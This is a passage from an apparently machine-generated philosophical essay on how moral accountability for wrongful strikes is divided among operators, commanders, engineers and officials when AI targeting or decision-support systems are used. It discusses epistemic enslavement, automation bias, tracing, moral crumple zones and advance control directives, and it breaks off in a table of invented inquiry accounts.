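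Cases where no one deceived the operator raise a problem for the argument. An operator who reasonably believes something false because a database was out of date seems to have much the same excuse as one whose superior lied. Both are excused because their ignorance was reasonable. A lie can make the ignorance more reasonable, because a competent liar hides contrary evidence and people have grounds to trust their superiors. But its main effect is to add a second person who should answer for the strike.

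### Van den Hoven's "epistemic enslavement"

The strongest of the older, related arguments involves no deceiver. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, the philosopher van den Hoven warned that computers may stretch people's abilities until "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". People can then do more than before, but they may become unable to think for themselves about what is right or to account to others for what they did. Van den Hoven called this epistemic enslavement in a 1998 chapter. *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) sets out and criticises the chapter's argument. The discussion concerns expert information systems, which store information or give advice for people such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

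A user is epistemically enslaved to such a system if they are epistemically dependent on it and work in what van den Hoven calls an epistemic niche. To be epistemically dependent is to have good reason to trust a source's claims without being able to assess them. An epistemic niche is a work environment that meets four conditions:

- **Inscrutability:** nobody can monitor or keep track of everything the system's computers are doing.
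- **Pressure:** the user has to make a decision, has very little time for it and cannot get extra expertise from outside.
- **Error:** the system may contain faults, such as a flawed model of the world, programming errors, or unpredictable behaviour that results from connecting it to other systems.
- **Opacity:** given the other conditions, the user cannot question the system in the ways people normally use to find out whether an expert is reliable.

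Christo's analyst fits the description well, with three minutes to decide, no translator and a rating whose grounds nobody could explain.

Van den Hoven infers that an enslaved user lacks intellectual autonomy, because the user does not know the grounds for the claims they accept. Such a user cannot decide for themselves what to do or fully justify their choice to others. These abilities are part of moral autonomy, so the user is not morally responsible for a disaster that follows from relying on the system. This reasoning would support the deception argument's conclusion, and a stronger one, even if everyone had been honest with the operator.

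Rooksby first objects that epistemic enslavement is too common to remove responsibility. Apart from the pressure, the conditions describe any reliance on experts whom we lack the skill to question and who may be wrong. By this standard Rooksby would be enslaved to a mechanic, to the makers of power tools and even to a pair of glasses. If such dependence removed responsibility, people would be responsible for much less than we normally assume. A defender of van den Hoven could reply that the pressure is what removes responsibility, since a driver who doubts the mechanic can go to another garage. That reply has some force for targeting, where short deadlines are routine. But a defender who makes it also concedes that dependence alone excuses nobody, and that an army that could have relaxed the deadline shares responsibility for the niche.

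Rooksby's second objection, which she considers more serious, is that enslavement does not destroy the user's autonomy. Van den Hoven had argued that people cannot simply choose what to believe, so users trained to trust a system are compelled to believe its output. Rooksby answers with a distinction from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. To believe something is to feel that it is true, whereas to accept it is to decide to treat it as true when reasoning and acting. An air traffic controller who has seen a plane heading for a runway may believe the runway is occupied but, because the computer is usually right, accept its message that the runway is clear. After a crash, the controller could argue that it was rational to defer, but could not claim to have had no choice about what to believe. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, resolved a similar conflict the other way. Keating recounts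 that Petrov judged a computerised warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not alert his superiors.

A user who cannot help believing the system may still have a choice about how to act. Rooksby discusses van den Hoven's example of French police officers who shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. The computer recommended no course of action. Even if the officers had no way of knowing that the listing was wrong, they remain answerable for the shooting, provided they had less deadly options.

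This example is only partly comparable to targeting. Killing the driver would be hard to justify even if the car had been stolen, so the false belief is a weak excuse. By contrast, attacking someone who really is an enemy fighter may well be justified, so an operator misled about the target's identity still has an excuse, despite having some discretion. Similarly, few people would blame a nurse for giving an injection from a vial that a pharmacist mislabelled, even though the nurse could have withheld it. The police example better fits an operator who approves a strike on a crowded building to kill one minor fighter, because that attack would be wrong even if the target were correctly identified.

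Cohen's distinction raises a stronger objection to the deception argument. Christo's analyst may suspect that Christo is harmless and still accept the rating, because the system has a good record or because a superior expects an approval. Such an analyst is not acting on a false belief about the target and, if they notice the conflict, can hardly think that the approval expresses their own view of the evidence.

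### Ignorance, reliance and lack of choice

Suppose the army tells its operators plainly that one proposal in ten is wrong and that three minutes of review will rarely reveal which. An operator who then approves a mistake doesn't know it is one, but nobody has deceived them about their role. The warning may be of little use to an operator who cannot get more time, but it removes the deception, so any excuse the operator deserves must rest on something else.

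People also rely on maps, radar and doctors without being deceived. A captain who hits a rock missing from the chart was wrong about the seabed, but knew the ship was following someone else's chart. Reliance becomes deceptive when someone misrepresents it. This would happen if a surgeon handed a patient a scan that only a radiologist can read, asked the patient to certify within three minutes that it showed a tumour, and later told an inquiry that the diagnosis was the patient's own. With an ordinary consent form, the patient agrees to the operation and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Much therefore depends on what an operator's approval is supposed to mean. It resembles the consent form if it means "strike on the system's recommendation", but the certified scan if it means "I have verified this target" and the operator had no means of doing so.

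An operator who must defer is often better described as lacking a choice than as deceived. In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) discuss clinicians who use machine learning in life-critical care. They argue that a clinician who cannot assess the system's output on the spot is morally obliged to comply with it, because departing from it would mean taking a moral risk the clinician could not justify at the time. Such a clinician need not misunderstand anything, and may know that checking the output is impossible.

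It is less clear that an operator has a similar obligation. A clinician can kill the patient either by ignoring a correct recommendation or by following a wrong one. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation may kill someone who was in no danger before, while one who holds fire can often wait for better evidence. The obligation to comply is most convincing when an attack is about to reach people the operator must protect.

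The deception argument also needs a constraint strong enough to excuse the operator but hidden well enough that the operator does not notice it, and these requirements are hard to satisfy together. An operator whose rejections always come back with an order to approve soon learns that rejecting a target has no effect. The constraint can stay hidden from some operators. A new operator may never have tried to reject a target, and one who saw the score before reading the evidence may sincerely feel that the evidence convinced them. After several months in a targeting cell, though, an operator is more likely to know about the constraint and be resigned to it than to be deceived.

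The choice of description matters because the excuses differ in strength. An operator has a strong excuse if they reasonably thought they had verified that the target was an enemy fighter. The excuse is weak if they knew that the target might well be a civilian and approved because they would have lost a posting by refusing. A threat of severe punishment would be a better excuse than the loss of a posting, but the operator would still have known that the target might well be a civilian.

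### How much accountability remains

A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. It applies when someone tells the operator that their review can catch the system's mistakes, knowing that it cannot. If the operator reasonably believes this and approves a strike they would otherwise have refused or delayed, they deserve less blame, perhaps none, and whoever misled them should also answer for the strike. An interface that unintentionally misleads the operator in the same way can reduce their blame just as much, but the fault may then lie with a designer or purchaser who should have tested it.

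Even this version does not remove the operator's duty to explain the decision. Investigators need the operator's account to learn what the operator was told in the briefing and shown on the screen. If the account proves accurate, it affects what consequences the operator should face. The courier with the parcel would also have to talk to the police, and might be the only person who could tell them where the parcel came from.

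Related work on technology also tends to describe a reduction in responsibility. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that AI aids to thinking can undermine users' autonomy and reduce their responsibility, but can also enhance their moral agency. Van den Hoven (1999) makes a more cautious claim in *Ethics, Social epistemics* than the one about enslaved users, writing that unreliable information on the web may compromise a scientist's capacity to take "full" moral responsibility.

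Van den Hoven still gave enslaved users a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure that conditions allow them to do their job without causing harm. As Rooksby explains, this makes enslavement "at best a partial excuse". Christo's analyst may have been unable to judge the case in three minutes, but could perhaps have told the commander a week earlier that three minutes was too little time.

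Rooksby thinks this asks too much of junior staff, who are unlikely to find faults that the system's designers missed. They also cannot tell where an error came from, because an information system carries both what the software generates and what people enter. A subordinate might therefore have to look for deliberate falsehoods by their superiors. Rooksby would assign the duty to the organisation first. Employees would still use quieter periods to reflect on how they work and to report oddities through channels such as an internal ombudsman. The difficulty of tracing errors also affects the deception argument, because an operator whom a superior did mislead may be unable to prove it.

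When people judge an operator less responsible, they do not automatically judge anyone else more responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that compared people whose AI support system left them six, four, two or only one option. Participants' ratings of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change with the number of options. These ratings are opinions and cannot settle who is responsible, but they suggest that excusing an operator may leave a harm that nobody else is expected to answer for.

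The excuse of deception also ends once an operator learns, from an investigation or a colleague, that reviews in their unit miss most of the system's mistakes. They can no longer approve a target believing that the review works. They may still be short of time and under orders, but they have to defend a decision to keep relying on the system when they know their review would probably miss a mistake.

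## The view that the operator remains answerable

An operator who knows that reviews in their unit miss most mistakes can still reject the target, ask for more time, or report to a superior that the review has become a formality. On the view that the operator remains answerable, someone who does none of these has to answer for it. Even if the operator cannot tell whether Christo is a fighter, they can notice within a few seconds that they cannot tell.

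### The case for holding the operator to account

Killing someone needs a justification, so an operator who has not found one should normally hold fire. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. Few people would accept lack of time as an excuse for shelling a village on an unchecked rumour. Filler adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas software can record the information it used and the options it rejected.

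The argument for holding the operator answerable is weakest when waiting would also get people killed, and much stronger when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. If an operator could be excused for approving a target because a colleague would have approved it anyway, the colleague could use the same excuse, and nobody would answer for the strike. Reporting the problem may also achieve more than rejecting one target, since it could change how the unit handles every later one.

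Filler writes mostly about commanders, and the chapter's main principle, "responsibility follows authority", only partly supports this view. In one of Filler's examples, a navy captain loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. The navy holds her responsible because her job includes building a crew that acts responsibly without her. A junior analyst, by contrast, did not build the targeting cell or set its deadlines. Filler therefore gives operators a narrower duty, to judge the context and use the system appropriately, and holds commanders ultimately responsible for authorising its use.

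### Meta-task responsibility

The duty to report a review that has become a formality is an example of van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility. Rooksby explains that it builds on two simpler duties from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. An operator whose task is to verify targets has a task responsibility to see that the verification happens, and a negative task responsibility to see that they do no harm in the process. The meta-task responsibility is to see that conditions allow both. Van den Hoven assigns this kind of duty to IT professionals as well as users.

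Rooksby divides the duty into an internal part, which concerns a person's own capacities, and an external part, which concerns other people and equipment. Her example is a man who has to feed his dog. He must keep Saturdays free and know which bus goes to the butcher (internal), and he may also have to make sure the shop has meat (external). Someone acting alone has to handle both parts, but Rooksby argues that in a group the external part belongs to the group as a whole, which then decides who will do it.

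For an operator, the internal part includes being rested, knowing how to open the original video behind a summary, and attending available training. Staffing, deadlines and data quality are external, so they are the unit's responsibility first. But reporting a problem is much easier than solving it. An analyst who cannot hire a translator can still tell the commander that there isn't one, and the commander then becomes mainly answerable for the lack.

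An operator who fails to report has done something wrong even if no strike goes astray. Whether that failure also makes them to blame for a particular death is a separate question.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers often answer that question by tracing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes cases in which a person does not meet the conditions for responsibility when they act, but is responsible because of what they did at a suitable earlier time, when they did meet them. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, for example, but is to blame for the crash because they chose to drink before driving.

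The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates how tracing applies to ignorance. John, who works at a fitness centre, presses what he takes to be a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him, unless he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button. Philosophers call such a choice a "benighting act", because it leaves the person ignorant later. Most hold that the resulting ignorance does not fully excuse the person, although some disagree.

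Accepting a post without training could be a benighting act, meaning an earlier choice that leaves someone ignorant when they later act. Suppose an operator skips a course that would have taught them that the system often mistakes farm vehicles for military trucks, and a month later approves a strike on a tractor. They did not know about the weakness, but they had turned down a chance to learn about it. If the course never mentioned farm vehicles, skipping it was still careless but did not cause this mistake.

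The operator could not have foreseen this particular strike when skipping the course. Some philosophers think that, to be answerable, a person must have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred, while others require only a more general belief, such as that someone might get hurt. The general requirement seems more reasonable for targeting, because anyone who joins a targeting cell knows that mistakes there can kill people.

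A harder problem arises if the operator did not realise that skipping the course was wrong. If ignorance excuses unless it is culpable, the operator is to blame only if they knew the choice was wrong, or if their ignorance at that point traces back to an even earlier choice that they knew was wrong. Many people never knowingly choose to be ignorant, so this reasoning could excuse a large share of ordinary wrongdoing. Wieland's *Ethics of ignorance* (2020) describes two rival positions. Volitionists hold people culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they should have informed themselves better. Attributionists hold people culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* objects that the volitionist version of tracing takes too narrow a view of the control that responsibility requires, and proposes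 an account based on people's capacities instead.

An operator who never wondered whether they were competent to judge strikes would probably have an excuse under the volitionist position, but would have none under the attributionist position if they hadn't cared enough to ask. The attributionist answer seems better here, since it would be odd if caring less about the people on the screen gave an operator a better excuse.

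Tracing blame to an earlier choice works less well when that choice was not really free. Armies assign people to posts, and a soldier who refuses one may face punishment. Many operators will also have accepted the job before anyone knew how many proposals the system would produce. The case for blame is then stronger if it rests on a later choice, such as returning for another shift without complaint after learning how little the review catches.

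### Weak and strong automation bias

Even a trained operator with enough time can make mistakes while looking at the screen. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two ways this happens. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system's cue without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the cue anyway. The absence of a warning can also be a cue, so an operator shows weak bias if the system gives no warning about a school beside the target and they never look at the map.

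Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias in high-stakes work as a kind of negligence, in which the operator intends no harm but ought to have looked. Strong bias involves deference. In their example, a radiologist's software classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist knows of two warning signs, the lump's irregular, spiky edges and the patient's heavy smoking, and thinks the lump is probably not benign. The radiologist still sends the patient home because the software seems more authoritative.

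Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to a system despite contrary evidence interferes with a person's autonomy and with the duty to exercise judgement. A human in the loop has to justify a decision with reasons about the case, such as what the lump looks like or who is in the house. Someone who defers instead offers a reason about the system, that it is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues find this insufficient when lives are at stake, because the person's role is to treat the system's recommendation as possibly wrong.

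One objection is that it may be rational for people who doubt their own judgement to trust a better source. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot check. They reply with the case of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The officer knows that the scoring software was trained on too few people with such incomes, but follows its high-risk rating anyway because the software has generally worked well. Despite the low confidence, the officer is biased, because the officer ignored a specific reason to distrust the software in this case.

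The reply is convincing for that officer but does not cover every case. Suppose a targeting system is right nine times in ten, and the operator notices something that is three times as likely to appear when a proposal is mistaken as when it is good. The odds that the target is good fall from nine to one to three to one, so it is still 75 percent likely to be good. The operator can reasonably still believe the system, but the strike now has a one-in-four chance of being a mistake. An operator who approves it has to explain why that risk was acceptable, and saying that the system is usually right does not explain this.

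People also defer to systems they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted software that predicts reoffending, but preferred to use it because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. They did not overrate the software, so this is not automation bias. An operator who similarly approves a doubtful target to protect their career is harder to excuse than one who sincerely overtrusts the system, though the institution that rewards approvals is also at fault.

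### When the operator had no time to check

Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could, with reasonable effort, recognise that it contradicts the system. A warning on page 40 of a file does not count if the operator has ten seconds to decide. They therefore reject automation bias as an explanation for deaths from the use of Lavender, insofar as its operators had no time to verify targets or act on what they found. They call such cases "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system.

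Nobody can neglect evidence that was out of reach, so an inquiry cannot fairly say that the operator should have looked harder. This removes one of the main arguments for blaming the operator, but they may still have been wrong to approve the system's proposal. Devitt separates negligence, where a person does not consider the probable harm, from recklessness, where they can foresee it and do nothing to prevent it. An operator who knows that one proposal in ten is wrong, and that they have no time to find out which, can foresee that some of their approvals will kill the wrong people. Approving anyway could be reckless, which is normally worse than negligent.

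Devitt also requires that a blameworthy person be able to intervene and have autonomy over their decision. The charge of recklessness therefore stands if the operator had a realistic option to reject a target or ask for more time. Otherwise, the people who set the pace are mainly responsible for the "wrongful use". Either way, the lack of time changes what the operator has to answer for. An inquiry should ask less about why they missed a detail in Christo's file and more about why they kept approving files they had not read.

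### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to this view is that it makes the operator a convenient person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. They absorb the blame for a failure although they had limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters and directed workers to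 cut corners when testing valves.

Elish finds a similar pattern in aviation. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The same could happen with an AI targeting system. If its specification leaves the final decision to a person, the system may count as working as designed even when it proposes a family home as a target, because the operator was supposed to catch the mistake.

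Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer took most of the blame. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction unless patients reported pain, and that investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known. Targeting operators are less protected from blame, because the reject button makes it look as if they could have prevented the strike.

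Elish's argument is about how the public and the press perceive blame. It shows that an operator's visible mistake is poor evidence of how much control they had, but not that operators are blameless. The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse. Simpson goes further and calls it exploitative to make someone liable for strikes they have no time to judge. That charge also counts against tracing, because if the army benefits from having someone to blame, it cannot settle the matter by pointing out that the operator accepted the post.

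Meta-task responsibility could make the crumple zone worse, since an inquiry could blame the operator both for approving the strike and for not complaining about the deadline. For the duty to be fair, operators would need a safe and easy way to report that they cannot check targets properly, and an inquiry would have to count an ignored report in the operator's favour.

### Accountability in degrees

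A defender of the operator's accountability can accept much of this by holding that the operator is only partly accountable. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, but they propose the principle for all systems that combine people and AI, which would include AI targeting systems. Ability would mean having the time, evidence and skill to check the system's proposal, and authority would mean being able to refuse it without a superior overriding or punishing the refusal.

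Suppose three operators receive the same proposal to strike a house where a fighter supposedly lives. The file contains, several pages in, a recent report that a family has moved in. All three can reject the target without penalty, and one proposal in ten is a mistake.

| Time per proposal | What the operator can check | Mistaken proposals per hour of work | If the operator approves without finding the report |
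| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | The summary and a map | 18 | Not negligent in missing it, but perhaps reckless in approving an unread file |
| 5 minutes | The whole file, but no outside sources | About 1 | Probably negligent |
| 1 hour | The file, new drone footage and the author of the report | 1 every ten hours | Negligent, without a good excuse |

The operator with 20 seconds has the best excuse for missing the family. But they still have to explain why they approved the target, because they are free to reject it and the house will not move soon. They may deserve less blame for each wrongful strike than the other operators would, but they see about 18 mistaken proposals an hour, and every one they approve results from the same decision to carry on without protest. If the commander punished rejections, the operator would deserve much less blame, and the main question would be whether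 they had reported the problem.

An operator with five minutes can find the report but cannot ask anyone about it. Reading the report and still approving the target because the system's score is high would be strong automation bias. The sensible choice is to reject the target or pass it to someone who can find out more. Missing the report is more forgivable if this is the hundredth file of a long shift, since a tired person may take in much less in five minutes.

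The operator with an hour has the most to account for, but does not necessarily deserve the most blame. Suppose they call the author of the report, who says that the family has left, and new footage shows an empty house. If the family had only gone out for the day, the operator must still give a full account of the decision, but may have done nothing wrong.

More time does not always mean more accountability. An operator who has an hour to review a file in a language they cannot read may be able to check less than one who has five minutes and a translator. If a commander overrides every rejection, even a careful hour-long review gives the operator little power over the strike.

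One problem with partial accountability is that an army could reduce what its operators answer for by giving them less time to decide. But the principle that responsibility should match ability and authority does not require the army to leave operators powerless. If the operator has 20 seconds, the army can satisfy this principle either by holding them less accountable for a wrongful strike or by giving them more time to decide.

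## The view that accountability belongs to those who build, authorise and field the system

On the third view, most of the accountability for a wrongful strike belongs to the engineers who built the system, the officials who approved it and the commanders who decided how to use it. They had months to think, could consult experts and could see how the system performed over thousands of cases. An operator who saw one case, and had only 20 seconds to judge it because a commander set that pace, can answer for only part of the strike.

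That argument depends on the operator's lack of time. Simpson goes further, arguing that even a commander with time to think may not be to blame for following the system's advice.

### A plan that looks wrong and may be better

Simpson's version starts from what he calls "unpredictable brilliance". His main example is AlphaGo's surprising move 37, which won a game against Lee Sedol. The experts watching would probably not have played it even if a program had recommended it. Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, who was judging the match, said people never play such a move "because it's bad".

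Simpson gives two reasons why AlphaGo could find it. The program had played thousands of games against itself, so it could try moves that human players had long dismissed. It was also built only to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it would choose a 90 percent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 percent chance of a large one. People like to win by a lot, and they treat a big lead as a sign that they are winning, which is usually but not always right.

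In simulated dogfights, an AI beat a human-controlled fighter jet 5–0. It tended strongly to fire while the two aircraft flew straight at each other. Human pilots avoid this because they might collide, and the rules forbid it in training. Simpson leaves open how well the result would carry over to real combat.

A headquarters using AI to plan operations would face the same problem with higher stakes. In Simpson's example, a system recommends sending a tank into a town, where soldiers hiding in buildings can easily attack it. The system may have calculated that few enemy soldiers are in the town, and that only a tank can get through in time to stop the enemy fortifying the far side and blocking a bridge. But the commander may see only the recommendation. If she rejects it, she may give up the advantage the army bought the system for. If she accepts it, the tank crew may die because the system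 was wrong. She cannot find out afterwards which plan was better, because nobody can fight the battle again with the other one.

### How blame moves away from the commander

Because a surprising plan breaks the usual principles, the commander can judge it only by the system's general reliability. Simpson thinks establishing this reliability is mainly the job of the people who developed the system, bought it and approved it for operations. If the commander follows their instructions for using it and the plan ends badly, she is not to blame. Responsibility rests mainly with the people or institution that authorised the system and regulate its use, and they are also the most likely to bear any blame.

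The step about general reliability is open to doubt, because testers could give the commander separate figures for different kinds of recommendation. Suppose they examine 100 recommendations, and 95 percent of the 90 conventional ones work but only six of the ten surprising ones do. The system then succeeds 91.5 percent of the time overall. A commander whose own plans work 70 percent of the time in both kinds of situation should, on these figures, follow the conventional recommendations and reject the surprising ones. She can do this without understanding any of the plans. If the testers gave her only the overall figure, much of the blame for a failed surprising plan moves to them, as Simpson's argument implies, but more of it stays with her if they gave her the separate figures and she ignored them.

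But surprising plans are rare, so their success rate is hard to measure. Six successes out of ten could easily come from a system whose surprising plans work either 40 or 80 percent of the time. Training exercises can add cases, but Simpson points out that a real enemy adapts in ways an exercise cannot reproduce.

Simpson also accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for a death the system causes. Some person or institution is always responsible, but they may have done nothing wrong. An army may sometimes attack a valuable target even though it expects a civilian to die, if the expected good outweighs the harm. Simpson thinks the same reasoning, which philosophers call wide proportionality, can justify using a system that will occasionally mistake a civilian for a fighter. He requires the risk to civilians to be lower than it would be without the system, and as low as technology allows.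 An army may not make its own soldiers safer by putting civilians in more danger.

These conditions leave more room for blame than the conclusion suggests. In the invented example of 100 proposals, careful review cut wrongful strikes from ten to two. An army that could have staffed such a review but chose not to would struggle to argue that nobody was to blame for the eight strikes it would have prevented.

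Simpson then extends the argument to unsurprising recommendations. Once the army has authorised a system and taken responsibility for its reliability, he argues, commanders deserve neither blame nor praise for following it. He expects a "post-heroic era of warfare" in which no general will earn the reputation of a Napoleon. This extension is harder to accept because the original reason for excusing a commander no longer applies when she can assess a conventional plan by the usual principles. She can infer from the system's approval for operational use that it is usually right, but that does not excuse her for overlooking a school on the map.

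### The comparison with medicine

Simpson considers an objection from several bioethicists, who argue that even if AI chose treatments better than doctors do, it could damage patients' trust in their doctors and weaken their say in their own care. If good results are not all that matters in a hospital, perhaps a commander may also refuse a plan that nobody can explain, even if it would probably work better.

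Simpson replies that the two cases differ over consent. A patient who wants to understand a diagnosis may turn down a better but unexplained treatment because the patient bears the risk, whereas a commander who rejects a better but unexplained plan puts other people at risk. Soldiers accept danger when they enlist, but nobody asks for their consent before each operation. In return, their superiors must not expose them to more danger than the mission requires. Simpson concludes that if the system's plan would achieve the mission with less risk to soldiers and civilians, "and this is known within their military", the commander has a duty to comply.

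There is now good evidence that a machine can outperform professionals in at least one such field. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from a medical journal, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Hospitals would normally send the hardest cases to specialists, so the first comparison overstates the AI's advantage. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, and that a hospital study is planned.

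A doctor who always followed this system would still be wrong in about one hard case in six. Whoever required doctors to always follow it would be accepting those errors in advance, which is a reason to hold that person accountable for them. But the researchers could measure the error rate only because they already knew the correct diagnoses, and an army rarely has known answers to check a system against. Simpson's duty to comply applies only when people in the army know that the system does better, which is much harder to know in war than in medicine.

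Simpson also treats the ability to explain a decision as one of the "softer" values that commanders must not put ahead of results. But explanations help produce results, because an army that cannot find out why a plan failed may repeat the mistake. The people most at risk from a strike may also be civilians, who never enlisted. They have a strong interest in the most accurate system available, but also in someone being able to explain why their house was targeted.

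### Deciding the limits before the attack

If accountability moves to the people who prepare a system for use, they must make decisions they can answer for. Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, argues that the most important of these decisions belong in the design stage. For example, soldiers who have learned that a white van may be carrying explosives will judge a white van they see by how it moves, when it appears and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If they are not, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for a life-or-death decision.

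Somebody also has to decide how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid one wrongful attack. Santoro wants the army to settle this beforehand, in line with its doctrine and the law, so that the answer does not depend on who is on shift or how tired they are. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of reviewing individual targets under fire. Designers and officials would answer for their own part, judged by the distinctions military justice already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who followed established procedures would be treated differently from one who ignored a known fault.

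The argument is strongest when the operator has, in Santoro's words, "no more information than the system itself possesses", and weaker when the operator can telephone a patrol that has just searched the van. Monitoring is also a slow way to find general faults. If a system's error rate rose from 10 to 15 percent, a monitor would expect to find 15 mistakes among 100 targets instead of ten, but an unchanged system would make 15 or more about 7 percent of the time by chance. The rise would be clearer after 400 targets, because an unchanged system would make the expected 60 mistakes or more only about once in a thousand times. But by then those mistakes would already have happened, and the monitor could count them only if somebody had investigated every target.

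Wood (2026) also puts the important decisions before the attack, but is writing about weapons that choose and engage targets without anyone's approval. For example, a commander might have an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. She can still use it responsibly by keeping it away from building sites and farms, or by sending it out at night, when tractors are unlikely to be in the fields. She can also limit its range and operating time, and specify which sensors must agree before it fires. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. A person in the policy loop can have meaningful control without being in the firing loop.

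Wood calls such a weapon a "will-extending" system because it carries out what a person has already decided to do. With a "will-offloading" system, people leave the decision to the machine and then act on its answer. Wood's main example is the AI decision-support system, which anchors people's thinking by giving its recommendation first. Good design and training can prevent this problem, but Wood warns that people who simply defer become "meat-robots pressing buttons", even if they formally make every choice. A weapon that nobody supervises during the attack may therefore be under better human control than a targeting system in which a person approves every strike.

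Wood and Simpson agree that a person who approves a recommendation may not really be making the decision. Simpson thinks the commander may be obliged to comply, with responsibility moving to those who authorised the system, whereas Wood regards such compliance as a loss of control. They disagree partly about whether to look at the analyst or the commander. One objection to Wood is that a commander could set limits for a targeting system as carefully as for an anti-tank weapon, by deciding in which areas it may propose targets, what evidence it needs and which buildings it must exclude. Wood replies that a commander using a weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas the user of a decision-support system comes in only after the machine has made a recommendation. That is true of the analyst at the screen, but the commander who set the limits may have thought the engagement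 through, and would then have much more to answer for than the analyst.

Those limits are of little use to an inquiry unless someone has recorded them. *Meaningful Human Command*, also by Devitt, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Before an operation, a commander would work with lawyers, engineers and other experts to decide what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. They would rehearse in simulation, slowing fast engagements and speeding up long, uneventful missions so that people could follow them.

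The resulting document would list the missions the commander has authorised, the risks she will accept and the records the system must keep. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. The commander who signs it would need to know the system in detail. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, a higher commander would have to understand every directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for using the system.

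Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has weaknesses. Much evidence shows that patients' directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and in ways few people anticipate. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt hopes that a machine will be easier to plan for, since a commander can restrict it to a few functions and it will not change its mind about the agreement. A signature also counts for little if the commander was misled, so a manufacturer that hid a known fault cannot pass responsibility to the commander.

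### Accepting responsibility for what nobody can foresee

Even a careful directive will not cover everything. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard have suggested closing the remaining gap with a "moral gambit", which *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) explains and criticises. Under their proposal, people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon would knowingly and willingly accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including things nobody could have predicted. They would do so as individuals, not as representatives of an organisation. The army would have to give them a system they could understand, full information about its risks, and independent ethical audits.

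Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because using an unpredictable lethal weapon would mean gambling with other people's lives. Their proposal is still relevant here, because an official who approves targeting software takes a similar gamble on mistakes that no test has revealed.

The gambit is more convincing as a way to decide who must answer for a failure than who did wrong. Accepting responsibility may not be enough to make someone blameworthy. An insurer agrees to pay for fires it did not start, but that does not make it to blame for them. Similarly, an official could promise to explain an unforeseeable failure, resign over it or see that the victims receive compensation. Whether she also deserves blame seems to depend on whether it was reasonable to use the system, given what she knew at the time.

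### When many people contribute

A directive or a gambit can identify who made a decision, but a large system depends on many decisions. The following accounts are invented examples of what an inquiry into a wrongful strike on Christo might hear.

| Person | Decision | Account given to the inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Built the software that rates people as likely members of the enemy force | It met the specification |
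| Testing official | Approved it for ranking leads that analysts would then study for an hour | Nobody mentioned three-minute reviews |
| Purchasing official | Bought it for the army | The tests were good |
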